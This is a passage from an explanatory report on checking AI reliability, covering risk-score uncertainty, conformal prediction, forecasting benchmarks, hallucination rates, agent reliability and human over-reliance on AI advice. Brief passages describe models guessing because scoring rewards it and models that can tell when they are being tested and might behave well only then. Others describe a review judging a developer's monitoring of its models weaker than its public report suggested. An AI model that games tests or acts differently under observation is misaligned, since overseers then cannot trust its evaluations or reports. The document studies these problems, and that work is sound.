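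Someone still has to decide what to do when the models conflict. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. This rule wrongly flagged 28% of the prisoners who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for the models they started from. But it missed 31% of the prisoners who did reoffend, compared with 17%.

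Outcome data can settle some disagreements between models. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a method that finds the people on whom two models strongly disagree and adjusts their scores. For example, one model might give 1,000 people an average risk of 40% while the other gives them 20%. If 350 of them reoffend, the first model is five points too high for that group and the second is 15 points too low. Correcting these errors makes both models more accurate, but it corrects only the average over the 1,000 people.

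### Warnings from similar cases

Shahbazi and Asudeh propose a warning for cases that have few similar records or whose similar records disagree. Calculating it requires only the data, so a judge could do so without access to the vendor's model and cite the warning as a reason for setting a score aside. In their experiments, models made more errors on cases with stronger warnings.

But somebody has to decide what counts as similar. A measure that includes age and convictions but leaves out employment will match the defendant with different people than one that includes all three, so the reference class problem returns.

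*Trust but Verify* (Chamon, Paternain and Ribeiro, 2020) describes a method that uses the model without any data. It searches for changes to the input that would make the model's answer clearer, and weighs the gain in clarity against the size of the change. This suits an outsider who has the model but not the confidential records behind it.

A defendant usually has neither the model nor the data. But a tester with labelled cases can check either kind of warning by seeing whether errors are most common among the cases with the strongest warnings.

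### Conformal prediction

These warnings come without a guaranteed error rate. Conformal prediction provides one by giving a range, or a set of possible answers, instead of a single answer. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who tells a patient how far a drug will lower her blood pressure. With invented numbers, the simplest version works like this:

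1. Train a model on some patients and hold out nine others whose results are known.
2. Predict the result for each of the nine and measure how far off the prediction was. Suppose the errors, from smallest to largest, are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 units.
3. To be right 90% of the time, take the ninth smallest error, which is 8. (With 99 held-out patients, it would be the 90th smallest.)
4. If the model predicts that a new patient's blood pressure will fall by 12 units, give her a range of 4 to 20.

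If the new patient and the nine others all come from the same population, her error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The range misses only if her error is the largest, which happens at most one time in ten. This is true regardless of how the model works or how good it is, though a bad model produces wide ranges.

An outsider can test the 90% promise by counting how many of 1,000 new patients have results inside their ranges. The count may differ from 900 because the 90% is also an average over the different sets of patients the developer could have held out. If the developer held out only nine patients, there is a 13% chance that the ranges cover fewer than 80% of future patients. With 999, coverage will almost certainly be between 87% and 93%. Distribution shift, where the new patients come from a different population than those held out, is a bigger danger.

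When the answer is yes or no, the prediction set can contain "yes", "no" or both. For a defendant whose true risk is 30%, neither answer alone would be right 90% of the time, so the set will often contain both. Such a set reflects the uncertainty but doesn't help a judge decide, except perhaps as a reason to rely on other evidence, as in selective prediction.

Like an overall error rate, the guarantee is an average, so it can hold even when the ranges are often wrong for a particular subgroup. If 50 of 1,000 patients are under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all 50 of them and for 50 of the other 950, and still be right for 900 patients, as guaranteed.

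### Why individual guarantees fail

Barber and colleagues explain that, without assumptions about the data, no method can usefully guarantee 90% for every patient. Earlier researchers had already proved that the ranges would have to be infinitely long on average.

Patients with detailed records are all slightly different, so the data contain nobody exactly like a new patient. Her blood pressure might fall by about 12 units, as it does for similar people. Or it might be that anyone with exactly her measurements has a fall of 60, while everyone else responds as before. The data would look the same in both cases, so a method has to give her the same range in both. For that range to be right 90% of the time in either case, it must nearly always include both 12 and 60. The same argument applies to any other number, so the range has to include practically everything.

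Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker guarantee, 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to widen the ranges until they miss only 1% of all patients. Even if all the missed patients belonged to one subgroup of the minimum size, the ranges would still be right for 90% of that subgroup. They proved that no assumption-free method can do much better. The guarantee must cover even strange subgroups that nobody would think of, such as the patients for whom the ranges fail plus just enough others to reach 10%.

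The defendant's 30% has the same problem. Barber (2020) examines how narrow a confidence interval for one person's probability can be in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* If everyone's true risk were 30%, an assumption-free 90% interval would have to be at least 83 percentage points wide on average, however many cases the researchers collected. A population in which everyone has a 30% risk produces the same data as one in which 30% are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to, so an interval that is valid for both populations must usually extend to 0% or 100%.

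Individual estimates can still be useful despite these results. If similar people have similar risks, statisticians can estimate those risks much more precisely. That assumption is reasonable for something like blood pressure, but an outsider has to accept it, because the data alone can't establish it for every person.

### Multicalibration

The proofs leave room for a compromise, because they depend on demanding a guarantee for every conceivable subgroup. A model can instead be right on average in each of a long list of groups, including overlapping ones. Computer scientists call this multicalibration. For every group G on the list and every score v,

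$$\left|P(\text{reoffends} \mid \text{score } v \text{ and member of } G) - v\right| \le t$$

where t is a tolerance, such as five percentage points. In the invented example, a score of 30% fails this test twice. It is too low for people under 25, of whom 40% reoffend, and too high for people with jobs, of whom 20% do.

A developer can fix this by repeatedly finding a group in which the people given a particular score have a different outcome rate, and moving their scores to match that rate. Each correction lowers the average squared error over the data, so the process eventually ends. The defendant is young and employed, so the two corrections may cancel out and leave his score at 30%. But that score would now match the outcome rate among young people who were given it and among employed people who were given it, and he could check it against either group.

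The amount of data needed to check a score depends much more on how small the groups are than on how many there are. Measuring one rate near 30% to within five percentage points takes about 320 people. Someone who checks 1,000 groups at ten score levels makes 10,000 comparisons, and needs about 1,750 people for each to keep chance from producing false alarms. That is less than six times as many people per comparison, and one person can count towards many groups. But if a group makes up 1% of the population and its members are spread evenly over the ten levels, finding 1,750 of them at each level requires records on 1.75 million people.

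Data on reoffending rarely include enough people to measure the rate at each score level precisely. Singh and Castillo had records of 17,542 releases from prison, but only 655 were releases of women. That averages about 65 for each of ten score levels, enough to measure a reoffending rate to within about 11 percentage points.

The main objection to multicalibration is that someone may belong to a group nobody listed. In the example, only 10% of young employed parents reoffended, but checking groups by age and by employment would never reveal this. A developer can add parents to the list only if the records show who has children, and there will always be another group to add. If the developer adds every possible group, the impossibility proofs apply again. Multicalibration therefore gives people a reason to argue about which groups belong on the list, and the public can at least read and criticise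 that list.

### Which claims about one case can be tested

Claim C, that the answer about this one case is right, means different things for different kinds of answer. When a model reports a bleed in the brain, the patient either has one or doesn't, and a specialist or another scan can often establish which in time to help. When a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, there is no fact to check yet, though the outcome can eventually show whether the prediction was right, unless a judge jails him because of it. If the model instead gives him a 30% risk of reoffending, neither outcome would show whether that figure was right.

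| Claim about the defendant or patient | Can an outsider test it in principle? |
|---|---|
| "He will reoffend" | Yes, but only after the decision, and only if he is free |
| "30% of people with his score reoffend" | Yes, with scores and outcomes for a few hundred such people |
| "That also holds in each of these groups" | Yes, with far more data if the groups are small |
| "Ranges made this way are right for 90% of patients" | Yes, by counting, as long as the patients don't change |
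| "Equally accurate models agree about him" | One conflict disproves it, but a partial search can't prove it |
| "His range has a 90% chance of being right for people exactly like him" | Not without assumptions about how similar people compare |
| "His own risk is 30%, whatever anyone knows about him" | No |

A court or hospital can therefore demand evidence for most of these claims, but it should ask which group any percentage is based on. A defendant's lawyer who is told only that her client has a 30% risk of reoffending doesn't have the information to check or dispute that figure. If she is told that 300 of 1,000 people with the same score reoffended, she can dispute it, for instance by showing that the 1,000 were mostly older or had longer records.

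## Language models: whether stated confidence matches results

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give a probability for almost any answer when asked. As with a defendant's risk score, checking whether these probabilities are calibrated takes hundreds of answers that somebody can mark right or wrong.

Forecasts of public events are especially well suited to checking whether a model's stated confidence matches its results. The model has to answer before anyone knows the outcome, everyone can see the outcome later, and people can forecast the same events for comparison.

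### Scoring probabilities

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each forecast and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives three events chances of 80%, 30% and 90%, and only the first happens. The squared gaps are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, so the score is 0.31. A forecaster who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The model did worse because it was confident and wrong about the third event.

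A forecaster can't improve her expected score by overstating or understating her confidence. If she believes an event has a 70% chance, she can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by saying 100%, where lower scores are better.

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. A reliability diagram shows calibration separately. To draw one, a tester groups the answers by stated confidence and plots the share that were right in each group. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. These invented results for 1,000 answers would lie below it:

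| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 116 | 58% | 2 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 15 points |

This model is overconfident, especially when its stated confidence is close to 100%. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of answers, is about 11 points. The model got 726 answers right, so stating 73% confidence for every answer would cut that error almost to zero, but users could then no longer use the stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

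### Forecasting against experts

The best-known public test of AI forecasting is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) explain in *ForecastBench* that models may have seen a fixed test's questions during training. ForecastBench asks about future events, so the answers cannot have leaked into the training data.

ForecastBench issues 500 new questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half from databases of things like share prices. Entrants have 24 hours to submit forecasts after the questions appear, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*.

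The human baseline is 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. They were ahead of every model in the first results. By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, as FRI reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores from about September:

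| Forecaster | ForecastBench score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| General-purpose language models | Just over 61 |
| Answering 50% every time | 50 |

The score is 100 × (1 − √B), adjusted for question difficulty, so a perfect forecaster would get 100. The AI systems that match superforecasters are specialised products, so a person who just asks a chatbot shouldn't expect the same accuracy. The top system in July, from Cassi AI, searches for news, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the forecasts of several models.

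#### An old human baseline

The superforecasters and today's systems answered different questions, two years apart. FRI adjusts for difficulty to try to make their scores comparable, but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss and revise their work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but earlier research also found that teams forecast better than individuals.

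A tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old data because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly six points, so the result is compatible with a modest lead for either side, but not with the 20-point lead the professionals had in the second quarter of 2025.

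The choice of bot still mattered a great deal. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In a separate Metaculus contest that ended in September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

#### Copying the market

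ForecastBench's market questions come with a price from the prediction market, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. An AI system could do well by copying it. In *The Copier Line* (2026), a pseudonymous writer called Dominus used ForecastBench's published forecasts and code to calculate what a pure copier would score. These figures are for market questions only, as of 11 August:

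| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Submitting the market's latest price, ten days newer | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters, who also saw the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than they would have by submitting the market price. Most of these systems therefore add nothing to a forecast people had already made. Cassi's system seems to be an exception, since it beat even the latest price. But Dominus tested 527 entries, and a couple of them would be expected to beat the market by luck.

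The superforecasters' score on these questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts never changed. ForecastBench's scale depends on the difficulty of all its questions so far, and the newer ones were harder. A reader who compared an April score with an August one would wrongly think the forecasts had become less accurate.

The evidence that the best systems now match expert forecasters is good, but it mostly concerns short-term questions that suit a tournament. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that they equal or beat top people on such questions but lists other kinds of question where this is unproven. One example is how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash, where at most one of the two results ever happens. The existing evidence is unusually easy to check, because outsiders can see the questions, forecasts and outcomes,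 and an anonymous blogger could recalculate the scores.

### Factual questions and guessing

Most people ask chatbots for facts rather than forecasts. When a model lacks a fact, it can decline to answer or guess, and a fluent guess looks the same as a correct answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, designed *AA-Omniscience* to measure how often models guess. The current version has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

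The main measure of guessing is

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

Artificial Analysis calls this the "hallucination rate". It leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the remaining questions, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had that rate in November 2026, when Artificial Analysis published *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 50% in late October. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon did far better, at 11% and 4% respectively. Argon's rate was the lowest on Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page.

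The page also gives a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. The net scores were 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus. With the guessing rates, that is enough to work out roughly what happened to every 1,000 questions:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 586 | 653 |
| Wrong | 46 | 173 |
| Declined or partly right | 368 | 174 |
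| Guessing rate | 11% | 50% |
| Wrong answers per 100 right or wrong | 7 | 21 |

Opus answered more questions correctly, but about one in five of its definite answers was wrong, compared with one in 14 for Carbon. Which model is more reliable depends on how easily the user can check an answer and how much harm a wrong one would do. The questions are deliberately difficult, so both models would make fewer errors on everyday ones.

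Artificial Analysis compares models with one another, not with people. A person given the same questions would get far fewer right but might admit ignorance far more often. The test therefore can't show whether a model's answers are more trustworthy than an expert's.

#### Why tests can encourage guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that ordinary tests lead models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". If developers choose the versions that score best, they will tend to choose versions that guess.

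Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If t is 75%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three. A model that is 60% sure would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2. AA-Omniscience's net score deducts one point for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile when the model is more than 50% sure.

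This explains why developers have had little reason to discourage guessing, but it doesn't prove that scoring is the main cause. Models also learn some facts from only one or two documents, and they would sometimes get those wrong under any scoring rule. Recent results do show that developers can reduce guessing. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis found that all but three models were more likely to answer its questions incorrectly than correctly. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor.

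GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% may not be comparable with the earlier, better figure of 51%, because Artificial Analysis changed the test in October by removing questions that had become too easy.

### Signals for a single answer

A model's guessing rate doesn't show users which of its answers to check. Four kinds of signal are available for individual answers, and each works to some extent.

#### Stated confidence

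The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it how sure it is. Rabanser and colleagues asked 15 models this after each task the models attempted. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. They were also better at telling their successes from their failures on customer-service tasks, but not on a set of general research tasks, where some of the newest models were worse at this. On those research tasks, a user could trust a model's average confidence but couldn't rely on its confidence in individual tasks to identify the failures.

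Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 customer-service tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, calibration improved, because the models had been confident about correct solutions that the key marked wrong.

#### Token probabilities

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to "B" can serve as its confidence in B. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy before the final stage of training, with an expected calibration error of 0.7 percentage points on one exam. After OpenAI trained the model to give responses that people preferred, the error was 7.4 points. The figures may be different for today's models, but they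 show that making a chatbot more pleasant to use can make its confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy.

With longer answers, a model might split its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", and so appear unsure of Australia's capital when it is only unsure of the wording. Many companies also don't give users access to the probabilities.

#### Agreement across repeated answers

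Someone without that access can ask the same question several times. If a model gives five different dates for a battle, it is probably guessing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) grouped answers that meant the same thing and measured how widely the model's probability was spread over the groups. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a similar measure that treated each wording as a different answer.

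With an AUROC of 0.79, many wrong answers still look reliable. The method is designed to catch errors that vary from one attempt to the next. A model that has learned a false date will repeat it every time, and that consistency will make the wrong answer look reliable.

#### Questioning by a second model

A second model can look for weaknesses in the first one's reasoning. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster tested a version of this in *Trust but Verify: Prover-Verifier Deliberation for Selective LLM Prediction*:

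1. The first model chooses an answer and supports it with three to five claims that can be checked separately.
2. The second model accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim.
3. If challenged, the first model defends the claim or changes its answer, and the second model decides again.
4. The system reports the answer with high confidence only if the second model accepts it and the first model never changed it.

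One study used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. When Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair reported high confidence in 77% of the answers, and 84% of those were right. With two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and its smaller "mini" version, the pair reported high confidence in only 43% of the answers, but 97.6% of those were right, or about two errors in 85 answers. The pair got about 63% of the remaining questions right.

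This is selective prediction, which the German breast-screening product also uses. The OpenAI pair made far fewer errors among its confident answers but left more than half the questions for someone else to answer.

The method failed on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions. With weaker pairs of models, the answers the second model accepted were sometimes no more accurate than those it rejected, or even less accurate, because the second model lacked the information needed to detect the flaws. So the method can fail on the questions where users most need it, and users who don't have the right answers may not notice.

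#### Errors that look like knowledge

Suppose thousands of web pages give the wrong year for a treaty, and a model has learned that year from them. The model will state it confidently, assign it a high probability and repeat it whenever someone asks. A second model trained on the same pages will probably accept it. All four signals would wrongly indicate that the year is correct, and combining them wouldn't help much because their errors have the same cause.

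Catching such an error takes evidence from outside the models, such as the text of the treaty or, in mathematics, a formal proof that a computer can check. Without it, users can judge an answer only by its tone, which can be equally confident whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Reliability in longer tasks

Models increasingly work as agents, which means that they take actions such as searching the web, editing files or issuing refunds. An error can then do damage before anyone reads the answer. Rabanser and colleagues' study, which first appeared in February 2026, divides an agent's reliability into four dimensions:

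| Dimension | Question | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Ran every task five times |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Asked it to rate its own confidence after each task |
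| Safety | How bad are its failures? | Had a language model look for broken rules, such as a wrong refund |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers gave them 165 general tasks from a test called GAIA and the 26 customer-service tasks whose answer keys had passed the check for errors.

The measure of consistency for one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. It is 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect consistency score. The researchers intended this because they wanted to measure reliability separately from ability.

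Over the two years, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability, an average of the first three dimensions, improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures well, but several did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because more capable models can attempt a task in more ways.

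Safety improved, as the newest models broke far fewer rules and most violations were minor. The researchers left safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still get a high score.

Inconsistency matters more when nobody checks the work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts can be useful to a programmer who reviews everything it writes. If the same agent handles refunds alone and its failures are independent, it has a 59% chance of getting five in a row right.

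The study used 26 customer-service tasks, so each task accounts for almost four percentage points. It also used only one set-up for each test, and a better one might make the same model more reliable. Its reliability measures include whether an agent takes the same steps each time, which would not matter to someone who cared only about results.

The study's newest models also predate GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. The fall in guessing on AA-Omniscience suggests that some newer models are better at identifying questions they can't answer correctly. But this covers only one of the four dimensions, and answering a question is simpler than handling a refund.

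### Why test results may not carry over to use

A model can do well in a test and worse in use even if the tester makes no mistakes. One reason is that test questions can leak into training data. Suppose a model can answer 60% of questions like those in a 1,000-question test, but its training data included 200 of the test's questions with their answers. It will get those 200 right and 480 of the other 800, for a score of 68%. Agents can also look up the answers to a published test while taking it.

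ForecastBench uses questions about future events, so models cannot have memorised the answers. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private. If models had memorised the published questions, they would score higher on those than on the private ones. Across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the published questions, so widespread memorisation is unlikely.

Selective reporting can inflate a score even if no test questions have leaked. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all of which are right 80% of the time, and tests each on 200 questions. The best version will typically score about 85% by luck alone. If the developer publishes only that result, readers will think the model is better than it is. A fresh set of questions would expose the difference, but only if somebody outside the company runs the test.

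Developers also decide how to define and calculate the figures they publish. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Later that day, OpenAI changed the rate to 2% and lowered the previous model's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. Fortune found the changes by comparing archived copies of the announcement (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs.

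That may well be true, but readers couldn't check it from the announcement. Artificial Analysis put the same model's hallucination rate at 51%. The two figures are compatible because they come from different tests, and Artificial Analysis calculates its rate as a share of only the questions the model failed to answer correctly. Customers who saw only one figure would get very different impressions of the model depending on which it was.

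Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which was which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Recognising a test can't help a model recall a fact it never learned, but it could let a model behave well only during the test. It therefore matters much more for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent follows rules when nobody is watching.

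Outside reviewers with access to a company's internal evidence can partly make up for these weaknesses. In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. METR judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out such aims.

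METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have had too favourable a view of the monitoring, and can correct it only by trusting METR's account of the missing examples.

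## Whether people trust AI advice when it is right

A model with a well-documented error rate is of little use to a doctor who accepts its mistakes and overrules its correct answers. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance, and the same person can do both.

### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls trust in a model warranted if the model's real reliability causes it. Suppose a doctor trusts a product because its screens look polished. If the manufacturer secretly made the predictions worse but left the screens alone, she would trust it as much as before, so her trust is unwarranted even if the product is good. This suggests testing whether trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust a model, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. The more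 their trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

Measuring only the average level of trust can hide both kinds of mistake. Suppose a product says whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour, and 80 of its answers are right. A doctor accepts 80 of the answers, which seems appropriate:

| | Doctor accepts | Doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Product is right (80 scans) | 64 | 16 (under-reliance) |
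| Product is wrong (20 scans) | 16 (over-reliance) | 4 |

She is right on 68 scans, because she accepted 64 right answers and rejected four wrong ones. If she had accepted every answer, she would have been right on 80. A colleague who also accepted 80 answers, but only the right ones, would be right on all 100. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trusting a model to be correct depends on knowing what distinguishes the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

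### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all right, to build up the readers' confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists gave the right rating:

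| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced readers also gave a wrong rating to a fifth of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion, so they relied on the AI too little in some cases and too much in others. If the rates in the table held for all of the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced readers were right on about 62% of them and the very experienced readers on 71%. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right on 70%.

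These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without any advice. In a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 cases both with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

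Experience seems to protect against wrong advice, but it is unclear how well, since even very experienced readers of mammograms were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. That experiment probably overstates the harm in an ordinary clinic, where a product would usually err on fewer cases than the experiment's 30%. But a product that is nearly always right gives its users little practice in catching its mistakes.

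### How a chatbot's wording affects trust

Unlike a radiologist, who can look at the scan, someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often has only the text of the answer to judge it by. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much people could learn from that text. Participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities and didn't show to the participants.

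For three models, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because the researchers chose questions spread evenly over high and low confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% of these correctly, so people used to more accurate chatbots could reasonably have guessed too high. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

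Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to this, because developers train chatbots to produce responses people prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones.

In a further experiment, the researchers had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants trusted the models more when the wording was more confident. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, participants' estimates were more accurate, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

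This did not make the participants' own answers more accurate. They mostly didn't know the subject, so learning that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Honest wording is more useful to someone who can look the matter up or ask an expert. It also can't be more accurate than the confidence it conveys, and Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, finds that current models are still overconfident on average.

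### Members of the public using medical chatbots

In a real conversation, the user also decides what to tell the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors. They had to choose between five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

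The models did very well when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. Most of that advantage disappeared in two steps:

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the whole scenario | 91% to 99%, depending on the model |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The models alone identified the right level of care 56% of the time, while participants did so about 43% of the time, with or without a chatbot.

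The first loss happened largely because people left out information. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with a message that lacked necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. A doctor would have asked for the missing details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical benchmarks miss this problem because they start from a case that somebody has already described clearly, and getting to that description is much of the work of a consultation.

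Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss happened because participants were poor at choosing among the suggestions. The models mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of those were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were relevant, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

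Some of the gap between the models and their users may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, so longer lists were more likely to count as correct, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. But the scoring can't explain why the chatbot users did worse than the control group, which was scored the same way.

Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. The models usually passed exam questions about the same conditions. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

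Bean and colleagues collected their data in the autumn of 2024, and today's models may be better at asking questions. Two trials from 2026 with medical students had different results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a pilot trial with simulated emergencies, a model did not make teams faster or more accurate. In three of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer. Members of those teams talked to one another less and often deferred to the model.

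Medical students probably know better than patients which symptoms matter, and this could explain the good result in rheumatology. The emergency trial suggests that such knowledge isn't enough when people are in a hurry. Neither trial shows how well a patient at home would do with a 2026 model.

### Are people and AI better together?

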